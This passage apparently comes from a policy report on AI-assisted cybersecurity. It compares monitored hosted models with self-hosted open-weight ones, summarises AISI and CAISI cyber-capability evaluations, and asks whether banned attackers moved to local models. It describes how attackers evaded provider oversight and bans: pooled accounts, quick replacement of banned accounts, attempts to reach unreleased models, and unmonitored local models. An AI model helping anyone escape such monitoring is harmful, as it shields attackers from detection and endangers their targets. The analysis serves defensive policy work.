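A host can record what its customers do without blocking any of it. Cisco Talos lists Baseten and Together AI among the companies that run a customer's chosen model without adding refusals of their own. Such a host could still keep logs and close the account of a customer who turned out to be a criminal. A penetration tester who moves there may avoid the false positives and still be monitored.

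A company's own audit trail can be better than a provider's records for judging whether work was legitimate. A bank's security manager can check whether anyone approved Tuesday's test of the payment system, whereas a provider sees only the tester's claim. An internal log is therefore a good defence against an employee who abuses the tool, but it offers no protection if the company itself is the attacker or if the user is a freelancer whose log nobody else can read.

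Internal logs also can't replace a provider's view across many targets. Anthropic could recognise GTG-1002's attacks on about 30 organisations as one campaign because the requests all went to Claude, though it cannot see what the same group does with other companies' models. Casper and colleagues note that the scattered use of open-weight models makes it hard to study their risks, weigh their benefits and drawbacks, or find effective places to intervene.

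### The case for running security work locally

Delangue and others think defenders are better off without this oversight. The records a provider uses to detect misuse also contain a copy of its customers' data, which during an incident may include working credentials and the details of an unfixed flaw. Lawfare, a publication on national security law and policy, says American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open-weight models, including lower cost, proven ability in security work, and the ability to run them in-house.

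A downloaded model is also safe from orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns about the risks of releasing weights, but it lists private hosting and freedom from providers' changes among the benefits of open-weight models.

A competent security team has good reasons to move to an unmonitored model, and concern about lost oversight doesn't really answer them. A hospital that moves its malware analysis to its own server gains privacy and reliability. The oversight it gives up mostly benefited the provider's other customers and the possible victims of attacks the provider might have detected. The hospital has little reason to put up with wrongful blocks for their sake, so a provider that wants to keep such users would have to block them less.

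The public loses little when one well-run team leaves. It loses more if most people in a specialty leave, because the provider then has hardly any normal work to compare an attack with. Teams can limit this loss by moving only the work that needs to be private. For example, an incident responder could examine stolen credentials on a local model and still use a hosted one to review code or explain a patch.

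### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Defenders who switch to an open-weight model give up some ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched open-weight models with hosted models that performed similarly and compared their release dates. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

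AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

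CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, similarly found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity and as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, overall. Both institutes rate GLM-5.2 lower than the *Business Insider* report did, which put it on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face probably accepted a somewhat weaker model than Fable 5's fallback because it would do the work.

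The gap also grows after an open-weight model comes out. By AISI's first test, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, but a firm still using it in September was seven months behind. A defender who wants to keep up has to replace the model regularly, whereas a hosted service makes newer ones available without new hardware.

Months are an imperfect measure of ability because progress is uneven. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. It warned that it couldn't predict from its results when open-weight models would match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest leading models.

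The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on long attack scenarios that every publicly evaluated model had failed at the end of 2025. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some of them, as hosted models had first done in early 2026. The best hosted models were still clearly better at long operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks and keep track of what it is doing. Fasano and colleagues' later comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview suggests a gap of about five months in building exploits, which is within AISI's range.

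How much a defender loses by switching to an unmonitored model also depends on which hosted model they can use. A defender whose requests keep falling back to an older model loses less than one with verified access to the strongest model.

Attackers face the same gap, but they gain more from privacy. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 in AISI's network test, and Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. A group wanting to repeat that campaign could therefore probably have found a capable enough open-weight model by June 2026, and no provider would have been able to notice. The group would have had little need for one of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

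The group would still have needed skilled people. Lawfare judges that attackers can't just tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that these models speed up experts' work. Cost is little obstacle, since AISI estimated that a long run of its network test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Opus model.

### Whether banned attackers moved to their own machines

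Cisco Talos writes that state-sponsored groups banned from the leading hosted models "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". It gives no source for this. If this is true, bans prevent providers from seeing what the most dangerous users do but don't stop them.

The closest support comes from the user who planned the campaign against Takaichi. According to that user's documents, police teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. The documents also describe the local models as already in use before OpenAI banned the account, so the ban can't have prompted the teams to adopt them. The campaign went ahead after a refusal, but OpenAI's description of the case doesn't establish that another model wrote the plan.

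Other reports describe attackers using several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarises OpenAI's finding that such groups typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts seeking help with phishing and malware that also asked ChatGPT about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models can be downloaded or used through a hosted service, and it is unclear from the plan which the group intended to use.

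Many attackers try to return to hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Chinese-linked groups that guarded against bans by pooling accounts from several providers or trying to automate account creation. A Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts that Chinese AI companies were using to copy Claude's abilities, new accounts replaced them within hours. Those companies needed Claude in particular, though, so they had less choice than a hacker who needs working code.

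Even a product that claims to be self-hosted may depend on a provider. Criminals could buy Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for producing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google traced it to several commercial AI products, including Gemini. At least some people who thought providers could no longer see their requests were still sending them to providers' servers.

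This evidence contradicts Talos's claim as a general description, but it comes mainly from companies that can see only the attackers who stayed or came back. A group that moved entirely to its own hardware would be missing from their reports. Most of the cases also began before GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap in June 2026, so moving may have become more attractive since. Some state-linked groups probably use self-hosted models, but no published case shows one moving to them because of a ban.

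Files that attackers leave behind are better evidence of which models they use, because investigators can find them whether or not a provider was watching. Lawfare reports that the research group OALABS obtained the working directory of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. The hacker had used hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In a separate case, Google's investigators found a previously unknown exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale, and may have prevented the attack by finding it early. The exploit's code had features typical of AI writing, including an invented severity score. The investigators did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but they did not identify the model, so it could have been another company's hosted service or a model running on the attackers' own machine.
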